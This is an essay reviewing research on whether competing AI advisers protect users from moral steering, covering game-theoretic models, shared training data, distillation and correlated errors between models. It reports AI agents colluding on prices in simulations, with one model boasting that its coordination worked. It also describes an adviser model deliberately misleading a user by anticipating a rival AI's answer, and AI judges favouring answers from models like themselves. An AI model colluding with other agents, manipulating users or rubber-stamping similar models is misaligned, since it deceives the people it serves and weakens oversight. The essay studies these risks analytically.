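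The paper also gives a reason to expect the condition to hold. If every developer aims at the user's values and misses independently, with no overall bias, the misses average out as more models appear. To be within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have more than

(ln(2 × actions × states) − ln δ) / 2ε²

advisers. With two actions, two states, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, that comes to 254 advisers, and Alice could still lose 0.2. Fewer would often do, since the formula covers the worst case. But advisers with correlated errors are worth far fewer independent ones, and no number is enough if they share a lean.

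The researchers also simulated the version in which Alice picks one adviser, giving her up to six to choose from. Her payoff in the worst stable outcome never fell below the predicted minimum. Going from one adviser to two brought a significant gain in most cases.

### What the user has to know

Alice knows what she wants from the start and is uncertain only about the facts. This leaves out much of moral steering, which works by changing what people want. One could treat the moral truth as the unknown state, but Alice would then need to know how likely each moral view is to be true and how each adviser's statements depend on which view is true. If she knew all that, it would be very hard to steer her without her noticing.

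The providers also have to anticipate each other. The paper gives an example in which a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer whose aims add up exactly to hers. The defendant is guilty with probability two thirds, and each lawyer plans as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer says "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones, the most he can include while still getting everyone he calls innocent acquitted. The judge is wrong in a third of cases, as often as if she had convicted everyone without listening. Developers who train their models without considering what rival models will reveal could leave users in a similar position.

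Anticipation can also help an adviser that wants to mislead. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an adviser that can predict what a second AI will tell the user. For example, if the user averages the two answers, the second AI will answer 60, and the adviser wants her to settle on 30, it can answer 0. This hits the target exactly when she is certain to consult the second AI. But no single answer works both when she consults it and when she doesn't, so consulting it unpredictably protects her better than always consulting it. This result depends on the user taking both answers at face value. A user who suspected the trick would discount the 0, and one who asked for reasons might notice that they were weak.

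Fixed behaviour is a reasonable assumption for an AI model that a developer trains at great expense and then releases. The paper acknowledges that the assumption may fit less well as AI agents carry more over from one conversation to the next. Advice would then look more like cheap talk, and users would need something like Battaglini's conditions. The paper also assumes that providers care only about what Alice does, but a company that earns money from each user has a reason to tell people what they like to hear, much as newspapers slant towards their readers' views.

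*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model from a single user to many users with different aims. If providers can tailor their models to each person, a version of the convex hull condition protects every user. If each provider has to offer everyone the same model, the advice can be useless in some stable outcomes, because a provider may withhold information from everyone to stop some users from acting on it. Personalisation, which people usually associate with manipulation, can therefore protect users, but only when there is enough competition. A lone provider could use the same tailoring to exploit each user separately.

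### Collusion between advisers

Rivalry between advisers offers no protection if they cooperate. If two advisers both overstate a daughter's duty, she could believe the lower estimate, and neither adviser could then gain by raising its own. But Battaglini points out that experts in this position can agree beforehand to exaggerate together. His method for questions with two dimensions resists such agreements, at least under standard assumptions about the experts' preferences.

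Most of the evidence on collusion between AI systems concerns prices. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated business. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts that the model later wrote, "my pricing coordination worked". In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a smaller model followed a larger one to high prices, so a difference in size did not prevent collusion. Agents in that paper responded to a plain instruction not to collude, but in the experiments behind *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), collusion occurred even with such instructions.

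Colluding on prices is probably easier than colluding on advice. Sellers can see each other's prices and adjust over many rounds, while chatbots that talk to someone separately don't normally see each other's answers. But advisers with similar aims may not need to coordinate, as with the two career advisers, who both kept quiet without communicating.

### When a wrong argument persuades everyone

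Most of these models are about advisers who know something useful and may not want to share it. They don't address Wei Dai's worry about a sincere adviser with a wrong but very persuasive argument. Training could easily produce such an adviser. If a developer tries to improve an AI's moral philosophy by having philosophers rate its arguments, the training rewards arguments that philosophers find persuasive, whether or not they are correct. Software can check a mathematical proof, but not most moral arguments. If several developers train their AIs this way, a bad argument that persuades one AI may persuade the others too.

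One reply comes from research on AI debate, in which two models argue and a human picks the winner. Its proponents hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A critic needs to find only one flaw, and a rival has more reason to look for it than the argument's author does. Even when people can't check the conclusion of a moral argument, they can check whether its factual premises are true, whether the conclusion follows, and whether the same principle would commit them to something they reject elsewhere.

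Rival advisers can check each other only if they are good at finding flaws. *Verification Required* (2026) tested five leading models in a game where one tries to persuade another with claims that are only partly verifiable. Models that were good at persuading were often worse at judging the claims they heard, though a method for improving their strategy made them better judges. So an adviser's persuasiveness is a poor reason to trust it as a critic.

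A better reply is that competition can help even if nobody finds the mistake. If rival advisers can make overwhelming cases for opposite conclusions, the user learns that feeling convinced is a poor guide on that question, which gives her a reason to put off anything irreversible. For example, a foundation that found the cases for and against a new moral theory equally compelling could hold back some of its money. This is probably the most that competition can offer against an error that no adviser recognises, and it works only if someone argues the opposing case well. Hearing the other side won't help if the wrong argument is more persuasive than any reply to it, perhaps because it exploits a weakness in how people think about ethics.

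## Why separately built models may come out alike

Separate developers use many of the same materials and methods, which could make their advisers alike. Some of this overlap is documented, but developers keep most details of training secret, so the rest is a guess based on how the industry works.

Models could resemble each other in their factual knowledge, style, refusals or values. Shared values matter most for moral steering. Shared refusals matter too, since chatbots that refuse to discuss the same subject will leave out the same arguments.

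### The component-sharing hypothesis

Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed that systems with shared parts, such as training data or an underlying model, tend to fail the same people. They called this the component-sharing hypothesis. To test it, they compared how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen by chance. For example, if two hiring systems each reject 10% of good applicants and their mistakes are independent, 1% of good applicants will be rejected by both. If 4% are rejected by both, joint failures are four times as common as expected by chance.

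On standard datasets for studying algorithmic fairness, sharing training data reliably increased joint failures. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model adapted to particular tasks, had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers adapted it. Cohen and colleagues cite this work as support for the hypothesis in both cases, but the evidence is stronger for shared data. The systems were also much simpler than today's chatbots, though a later regression on language models' mistakes, covered in the next section, suggests the same pattern.

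### Text from the same web

Many developers have trained on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and on Wikipedia, books and public code. Few leading developers now publish a full list of their training data, so outsiders cannot measure the current overlap. It is probably large, because developers collect data from the same web.

Models trained on overlapping text should reproduce the same facts and misconceptions. They could also pick up the moral assumptions most common in English writing online. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a review of research on the diversity of model outputs, describes these as the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. It attributes models' tendency to share them partly to skewed training data and unequal access to the internet. This explanation is plausible, but a model trained only on such text can reproduce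 many outlooks, so something else must determine which one appears in its answer when a user simply asks a question.

### Human feedback and post-training

Developers buy example answers and ratings from specialist contractors. Some contractors, such as Scale AI and Surge AI, have worked for several leading developers, so the same people may have judged rival models. Each developer gives its raters guidelines, but most of these are private, so any similarity between them is inferred. If the guidelines are similar, the models will probably share a style and refuse similar requests. They may also share values where raters reward answers they agree with.

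There is better evidence that post-training changes a model's opinions. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the opinions of nine now-obsolete models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of American survey respondents. Some were base models, trained only on internet text, and the others had been tuned on human feedback. The tuned OpenAI models had moved towards the opinions of liberal, well-educated and better-off Americans.

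Faulborn and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, found a similar shift in newer models. Base models had an overall political bias close to zero, though this estimate was uncertain because they often answered badly. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, were further left. Adding text to the prompt didn't move these models to the other side of the political spectrum, and model size made little difference.

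Neither comparison isolates which part of post-training is responsible. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by training base models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families on the same two sets of examples. One set, WildChat, contained real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and the other, Alpaca, contained synthetic task instructions with answers. They tracked the models' stances on 550 questions about 11 topics, including abortion and immigration.

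After training on WildChat, both Llama and Qwen models gave mostly neutral answers about immigration. In the smallest Llama model, the probability of a neutral stance rose by 38 percentage points in less than a tenth of the training. The same model trained on Alpaca became 15 points more supportive of immigration and only 1 point more neutral. Base models from different developers can therefore end up with similar stances because they learned from the same examples. The neutrality here probably came from GPT-3.5, which often gave neutral answers or declined to take sides.

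Post-training usually has a further stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Bhatia and colleagues found that this stage did little to change stances, because both answers in a pair usually expressed similar values. That conclusion seems a little too strong, since two of the three methods they tried raised support for climate action, one by 20 points and the other by 27.

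A small imbalance in the training examples can also produce a larger one in the model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed. They trained models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. On the questions covered in training, the models favoured the more common side more often than it appeared in the examples. They leaned the same way, but less strongly, on other questions. Models that reasoned before answering stayed closer to the proportions in the data.

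If several developers' raters lean slightly in the same direction, their models could share that lean and agree with each other more than the raters do.

A model that gives neutral answers may still have a leaning. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes the alignment of one Llama model as shallow, with its partisan structure intact underneath. Two chatbots that both decline to take sides on abortion might therefore raise different considerations on a less obviously political topic.

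### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation is well documented and is probably the most direct way for one developer's model to influence another's. Elon Musk testified in April 2026 that his AI company, xAI, had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent (Semafor, *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models*, 2026).

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that distillation from US models had spread into mainstream industrial use. In one project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to train a Qwen model. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation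 the main reason Chinese models have caught up, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one of several factors.

*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting over 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China, so it stands to benefit if the accusation is believed. It says the companies mostly wanted to copy Claude's abilities in coding, reasoning and using software tools. Copying these would make models more alike in skill and perhaps in style, but not necessarily in values.

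Two of DeepSeek's alleged uses of Claude bear more directly on values. It had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which could pass Claude's sense of a good answer on to DeepSeek's models. It also had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid topics that Chinese content rules restrict. If so, DeepSeek used Claude to make its own models behave differently from Claude.

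A model might also pick up another model's values from unrelated training material. Liu and colleagues tested this by making pairs of teacher models with opposite leanings. The teachers answered questions from three tests that covered pronoun puzzles, exam subjects and school mathematics and contained no explicit opinion questions. The researchers then trained small student models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families on 5,000 answers at a time. In every combination, the students differed in the same direction as their teachers. The size of the difference varied and was smallest for the Qwen student.

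### Subliminal learning

A more extreme version of this effect is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In one experiment, they told a teacher model to love cats and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They removed any output that wasn't purely numbers in the right format, then trained a student model on the rest. After training, the student named cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

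The transfer largely disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain this mathematically. If two models start with the same internal numbers, training one to imitate the other's outputs makes it more like the other overall, even when the outputs have nothing to do with cats. This isn't guaranteed when the models start with different numbers.

Later work has mostly confirmed that the effect is much weaker between model families, but disagrees about whether it vanishes:

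- Blank and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction for cats, dogs or tigers.
- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports an experiment with a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. A Qwen student then named cats in 57–80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.
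- Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used mostly small research models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, typically by about 35 percentage points more than their matched control. Between Pythia and OLMo, only 14% did, and their typical gain was 2.5 points.

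The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on a training method that adds a small adapter to a model instead of changing all its parameters. The effect also tended to weaken or disappear when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. But Tang and colleagues got transfer while changing all the parameters, so the adapter can't be the whole explanation.

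Tang and colleagues also tried a form of distillation in which the student writes ordinary text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. A preference for bears then passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Developers usually can't see a commercial rival's full probabilities, so this mainly matters when they use open models or their own as teachers.

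The barrier between model families gives limited reassurance about moral advice, because developers who distil a rival's chatbot mostly train on its written answers and code, not on random numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which traits crossed between families through natural language, and Liu and colleagues found the same with test answers. But all these researchers deliberately gave their teacher models strong preferences, and none traced a moral view from one commercial chatbot to another.

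### Building on the same model

A company can avoid much of the cost of training by starting from a model that someone else has released for anyone to download and modify. The resulting model can keep everything from the original, including its facts, style, refusals and values, except where later training changes them.

People adapt open models on a large scale, and they concentrate on a few. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), 69% of new adaptations of open models were based on Qwen by February 2026, and 11% on Llama. These figures count models, most of which probably have few users. But *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that prominent American developers were also building products on Chinese open models.

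Users may not know which model a product was built on. The American coding company Cursor launched its Composer 2 model without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and confirmed this only after users found references to Kimi, according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor told VentureBeat and others that about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into its own training. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, Composer 2 may have inherited some of Claude's habits through Kimi.

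More training doesn't necessarily remove an inherited leaning. Liu and colleagues tried to rebalance models that favoured one party. Further training on example answers worked if the examples were roughly balanced. A common method that trains on preferred and rejected answers changed the models little unless the new data clearly favoured the other party. Some sequences of methods couldn't restore balance with any mixture of data. Two apps built on the same base model could therefore share a moral leaning even if both companies had done a lot of their own training.

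### Benchmarks, laws and customers

Developers also compare their models on the same public benchmarks, which gives them a reason to improve the same skills. This would mainly make models alike in factual knowledge and reasoning, though a safety benchmark that rewards refusing certain requests could also lead them to refuse the same requests.

Laws have a similar effect. Developers in most countries have to stop their models from producing child sexual abuse material, and those selling to hospitals or schools have to satisfy many of the same rules. Developers also want the same large customers, few of whom want a chatbot that tells their staff what to think about abortion. This probably encourages a cautious, neutral style, but nobody has measured how much.

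But a neutral style can imply a moral view. If every developer adopts it to avoid complaints, each chatbot may tell the daughter that her decision is a matter of personal preference, which is a contested position.

### What pulls models apart

Developers' published statements of principles differ in approach. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 largely explains the reasons for Claude's intended behaviour and relies on Claude to apply them. OpenAI's Model Spec gives more weight to a chain of command, in which the company's rules take priority over instructions from businesses, which in turn take priority over requests from users.

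Despite this difference, the two companies want similar behavior from their models when a user asks whether abortion is wrong. Anthropic wants Claude to be as reticent as a judge or civil servant, and gives the ethics of abortion as an example of a topic that calls for this. Claude may decline to give its opinion while admitting that it has one. OpenAI wants its models to take an objective point of view, present the significant positions fairly and avoid pursuing an agenda of their own. A user would probably get a balanced summary from either company's model.

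The documents could produce larger differences on questions that neither company treats as controversial, where a model relies more on its own judgement. Users can read both documents, but reading them won't show how closely a model follows its document or how it will weigh a father's needs against a career.

Owners can also intervene directly, as the record of xAI's chatbot Grok shows. In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, and began publishing those instructions. That July, Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was polarisation driven by misinformation. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and Grok soon named low birth rates instead. The same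 month, users noticed that a new version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contested questions.

Interventions like these can give a model different values from its rivals, even when its developer has trained it partly on a rival's answers. Users noticed the South African remarks because they were so out of place, and the change on birth rates because Musk had announced it publicly. A subtler change, such as giving one side's arguments a little more space, would be hard to notice in a single conversation. Someone who asked another developer's chatbot the same question would be more likely to notice it, unless that chatbot had the same slant.

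## Whether different models make the same mistakes

Researchers can measure shared error most directly on questions with known answers. Two models may give the same correct answer simply because both know it, but if they give the same wrong answer, the match must have another explanation.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a question wrong. It used answers from two public leaderboards. One of them, Stanford University's HELM, had 71 models, many of them commercial, and about 14,000 four-option questions on subjects from abstract algebra to US foreign policy. On HELM, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time.

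The other leaderboard is run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. It supplied 349 models and about 12,000 harder questions, most with ten options. Random picks would match about 13% of the time, but pairs of models matched 42% of the time. Every pair matched more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM.

Some models' mistakes match so closely that they suggest a common origin. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, picked the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two, but a person who consulted both could well have been consulting the same model twice.

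To find out which pairs were most alike, the researchers fitted a regression, a formula that predicts a pair's agreement from its characteristics. For HELM it was

agreement when both are wrong = 0.602 + 0.022s + 0.055a₁ + 0.054a₂ + 0.026a₁a₂

Here, s is 1 if the models come from the same developer and 0 otherwise. The terms a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies, in standard deviations above or below the average. A standard deviation measures how widely the models' accuracies spread. Two average models from different developers should give matching answers 60% of the time when both are wrong. That rises to 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate and falls to 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. Having the same developer adds only two percentage points. Two of the best models from rival developers should therefore match more often when both are wrong than two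 weak models from a single developer. But the better models also make fewer mistakes, so they may still share fewer errors overall.

On Hugging Face, where more is known about how each model was built, having the same base architecture added about eight points and having the same developer added about seven. This fits the component-sharing hypothesis, that systems with shared parts tend to fail together, although a regression can't prove that the shared parts caused the shared mistakes.

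Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, which is closer to a matter of opinion. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations and treated their own ratings as correct. By that standard, the errors of two typical models from different developers had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this shared error may be reasonable disagreement with the researchers, since there is no fact about exactly how well a résumé fits a job.

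They then simulated 20 firms that each used a different model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About a fifth of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each firm had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates whom any sensible firm would reject. Gorecki and Hardt, in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 models and found that they are similar, but that changing the prompt produces some variety.

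### A measure that allows for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared models on all their answers, right and wrong. Two accurate models will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They call their measure CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

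CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Each model assigns a probability to each option. Observed agreement is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each picked an option according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is that same chance for two independent models of the same accuracy whose mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options.

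Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions, and both would pick the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 1.3%. Their expected agreement is therefore 65.3%. If they actually agree 80% of the time, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A CAPA of zero means they agree as often as independent models would, and a negative value means they agree less often.

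Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models were more similar to each other. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, as nearly all chatbots are.

They also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct ones, much as a second adviser might check the first. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%. A second chatbot may approve the first one's wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake.

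### Are the models similar or the questions hard?

Both comparisons depend on an assumption about how often unrelated models would agree, called a baseline. The chance rates in Kim and colleagues assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. Suppose three quarters of the people who get a question wrong choose the same wrong option, and the rest split evenly between the other two. Two people who got it wrong independently would then give the same answer 59% of the time, almost as often as models do on HELM.

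CAPA also assumes that all questions are equally hard. Suppose, for example, that two advisers answer 100 yes-or-no questions, half easy and half hard. Each adviser is right on 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, and their mistakes are independent within each half.

| | 50 easy questions | 50 hard questions | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adviser's wrong answers | 5 | 25 | 30 |
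| Both wrong, if the baseline ignores difficulty | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Both wrong, if the baseline includes difficulty | 0.5 | 12.5 | 13 |

The advisers are both wrong on 13 questions, which is the number an analyst would expect after accounting for the questions' difficulty. An analyst who knows only that each adviser is wrong 30% of the time would expect 9, and may mistake the extra 4 for evidence that the advisers think alike.

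Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this correction to the same two leaderboards. (Nikhil Garg also worked on the paper by Kim and colleagues.) They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They treated every answer option as a separate item to account for tempting wrong options too. When they assumed that all items were equally difficult, the models' errors looked at least as correlated as in the earlier papers. When they let difficulty vary, most of the excess correlation shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

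Goel and colleagues concluded that question difficulty mattered little, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. But they were asking whether difficulty explained why similarity rose with accuracy. Difficulty could still account for much of the overall agreement.

The correction has a serious weakness because it must infer how difficult the questions are from the models' own mistakes. Suppose the 50 hard questions in the table are hard only for models trained on the same misleading web pages. An analyst who tests only such models will classify the questions as hard and find no sign that the models are alike. If the analyst adds several models trained on other text and they get 90% of those questions right, the analyst can see that the questions weren't hard in general and that the original models shared a fault.

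Jo and colleagues found this pattern in real data. When they analysed only OpenAI's models from HELM, the models seemed unrelated. As they added models from other developers, correlations appeared among the same OpenAI models. Similarly, 40 versions of one standard method for predicting people's incomes looked independent until the researchers added other methods to the comparison. If every developer's models had become alike, this kind of test could therefore fail to detect it.

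Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. Analysts therefore have to decide which causes of agreement to treat as innocent before they can say how much agreement remains unexplained. Jo and colleagues recommend choosing baselines on theoretical grounds, trying several, and investigating if the results differ. Their own results differed, so they looked for structure in how the models' abilities varied. On HELM, almost all the variation was in overall ability, which could mean that the models' mistakes are independent or that the models are too uniform to tell. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters, which seemed to reflect who had made the models and what they were made from, and didn't match strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues concluded that some real monoculture exists among the Hugging Face models.

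Knowing why two advisers make the same mistakes helps in deciding what to do about it. Looking for a more unusual adviser might help if the questions are hard only for models with similar training, but it won't help much if they are hard for everyone. A person who just wants a second opinion may not care about the reason, because both advisers in the table are wrong on 13 questions in 100 either way, and the effective number of advisers depends on the total correlation.

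### Measuring difficulty in other ways

One way around the problem is to measure difficulty without using the models. Kohli, whose nine judges were worth about two independent votes, had labels from 100 people for every item and treated an item as harder when those people disagreed more. The judges' majority was right 72% of the time, about 22 percentage points below Kohli's prediction for independent judges of the same quality. Differences in difficulty explained about 7% of this shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer scale. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they had been independent. Kohli also estimated that panels of ten people would be worth between four and six independent votes on tasks like these.

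These results suggest that the models share faults that difficulty can't explain, but the items that divide people aren't necessarily the ones that are hard for a model. The answer key is also just the majority view of the 100 people. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of their mistakes were to call two statements contradictory when most people had not, so the models may just have a stricter standard for what counts as a contradiction.

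In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often the pair's wrong answers to a question would coincide by chance, which gave a higher rate for questions with a tempting wrong option. They also measured how similarly the two models constructed their answers to unrelated open-ended prompts, by checking how much better a compression program could shrink the answers together than separately. Pairs that constructed their answers differently shared somewhat fewer mistakes on all ten sets. Once the researchers held this measure fixed, pairs whose answers differed more in meaning did not share fewer mistakes.

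When Tieman and Markou used their measure to choose panels of five models, the majority gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than the majority on equally capable panels. The gain is modest, but it suggests that people could choose a more useful set of advisers by testing how the models behave than by looking at who made them.

### Forecasting real events

Forecasting resembles advice more than an exam does, because the model has to weigh considerations and say how confident it is. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, about events whose outcomes became known between 2019 and 2025. Each error was the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors of GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.82, and Gemini's correlated with theirs at 0.75 and 0.74, for an average of 0.77. Because some outcomes were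 probably in the models' training text, Spiro removed the 27% of questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence, and the average hardly changed.

Forecasters' errors can be correlated even if they share no misconception, so the correlation between models needs a baseline. When something happens that nobody expected, all forecasters err in the same direction, and two who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro cites earlier research in which human forecasters' errors typically had correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but those people were answering different questions from the models. A comparison with individual people on the same Metaculus questions would be more informative. The models' shared tendency to overestimate the chance of a yes is better evidence that they have a fault in common.

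Spiro also checked whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that Metaculus users had forecast both before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The users' combined forecasts moved slightly towards the models' predictions, but mostly because they moved towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro estimated that the forecasts moved about 2% of the way towards the models' predictions, with a 95% confidence interval from −3% to 7%. Spiro therefore detected no transfer of errors, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one estimated, and Spiro thinks a proper test would need about 500 questions. Metaculus users are also skilled forecasters who did much better than all three models, so they had little reason to defer to the models. Someone who consults a chatbot because they don't know what to think may be easier to influence.

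People may have influenced the models more than the models influenced people. Even before ChatGPT's release, Metaculus users tended to be biased on the same topics as the models. For example, both overestimated the chance of a yes on technology questions by about 25 percentage points. Spiro had only five topics to compare, so the resemblance could be a coincidence. But if models pick up their biases from the same writing that shapes their users, a user could consult several models and get the same mistake from each.

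### Newer models and different developers

Most of the models in the leaderboard and forecasting tests date from 2024 or earlier. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested up to 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models still shared many mistakes. In a smaller set of 15, the average error correlation on a mix of fairly easy tests was 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different ones. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

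Chen was more interested in how often every model fails on the same question, because a user who chooses among their answers will then be wrong however carefully she compares them. The correlations between pairs of models don't determine this rate. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and no two have correlated errors. All three could be wrong on a quarter of the questions, with exactly one wrong on each of the rest. It is also possible that they are never all wrong together, with exactly two wrong on three quarters of the questions and none wrong on the rest.

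In Chen's tests, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. That is more than twice the rate Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. On a set of 63 hard programming problems, 18 models all failed on the same 5.

For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. Chen then removed the options from 79 questions on the same test, so that the models had to write their own answers, and there were 10 questions that every model got wrong. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model is likely to pick the right answer by luck. People who ask for moral advice rarely list options, so the test with written answers is probably the better guide, although it was small and a panel of five AI models graded it.

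Other researchers have also found that choosing a different developer helps less than one might hope. In each of the three most similar pairs among Kohli's nine judges, the two models came from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar pair. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number of judges fell slightly, from 2.18 to 1.93.

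*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities. Models from the same family did not make noticeably more similar errors than models from different families. The error correlation was 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from two different models, so asking a second model added something that asking the first one again would not. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers in the answer key, which could make models look alike, made little difference.

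Even when a different developer does reduce the correlation, the benefit may be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the answer is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of the claims. Reducing r to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate while leaving r at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 open models, whose verdicts they read from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8%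 to 8.9%. When they read the verdicts another way, joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. For factual questions, a second adviser's accuracy therefore usually matters more than who made it.

### From factual mistakes to moral advice

These results apply most directly to the factual side of moral advice. Whether the woman with the frail father should stay depends partly on how quickly he is likely to decline and how well a care agency would look after him. If two chatbots both overestimate how well he would do without her, they may both wrongly tell her that she can safely leave, even if one gives much more weight to family duty than the other.

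The correlation between models' errors on science questions can't be used to estimate the correlation in ethics. The correlation in ethics might be lower, because developers all want the same answer to a chemistry question but may want different responses to a question about what people owe their parents. It might also be higher, if the models share a conventional opinion or a habit of staying neutral.

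As models improve at mathematics, they have fewer mistakes to share, even if the remaining ones are more alike. Ethics may be different, because developers have no answer key for improving a model's moral judgement. Models' moral judgements could therefore become more alike without getting better.

The baseline problem is also worse for moral questions. A researcher would need to know that two advisers' answer is right before saying that they agree only because the question is easy. Researchers could measure difficulty by how much people disagree, as Kohli did. But if they also treated the majority view as correct, they would count an adviser as mistaken for condemning slavery in a society that accepted it.

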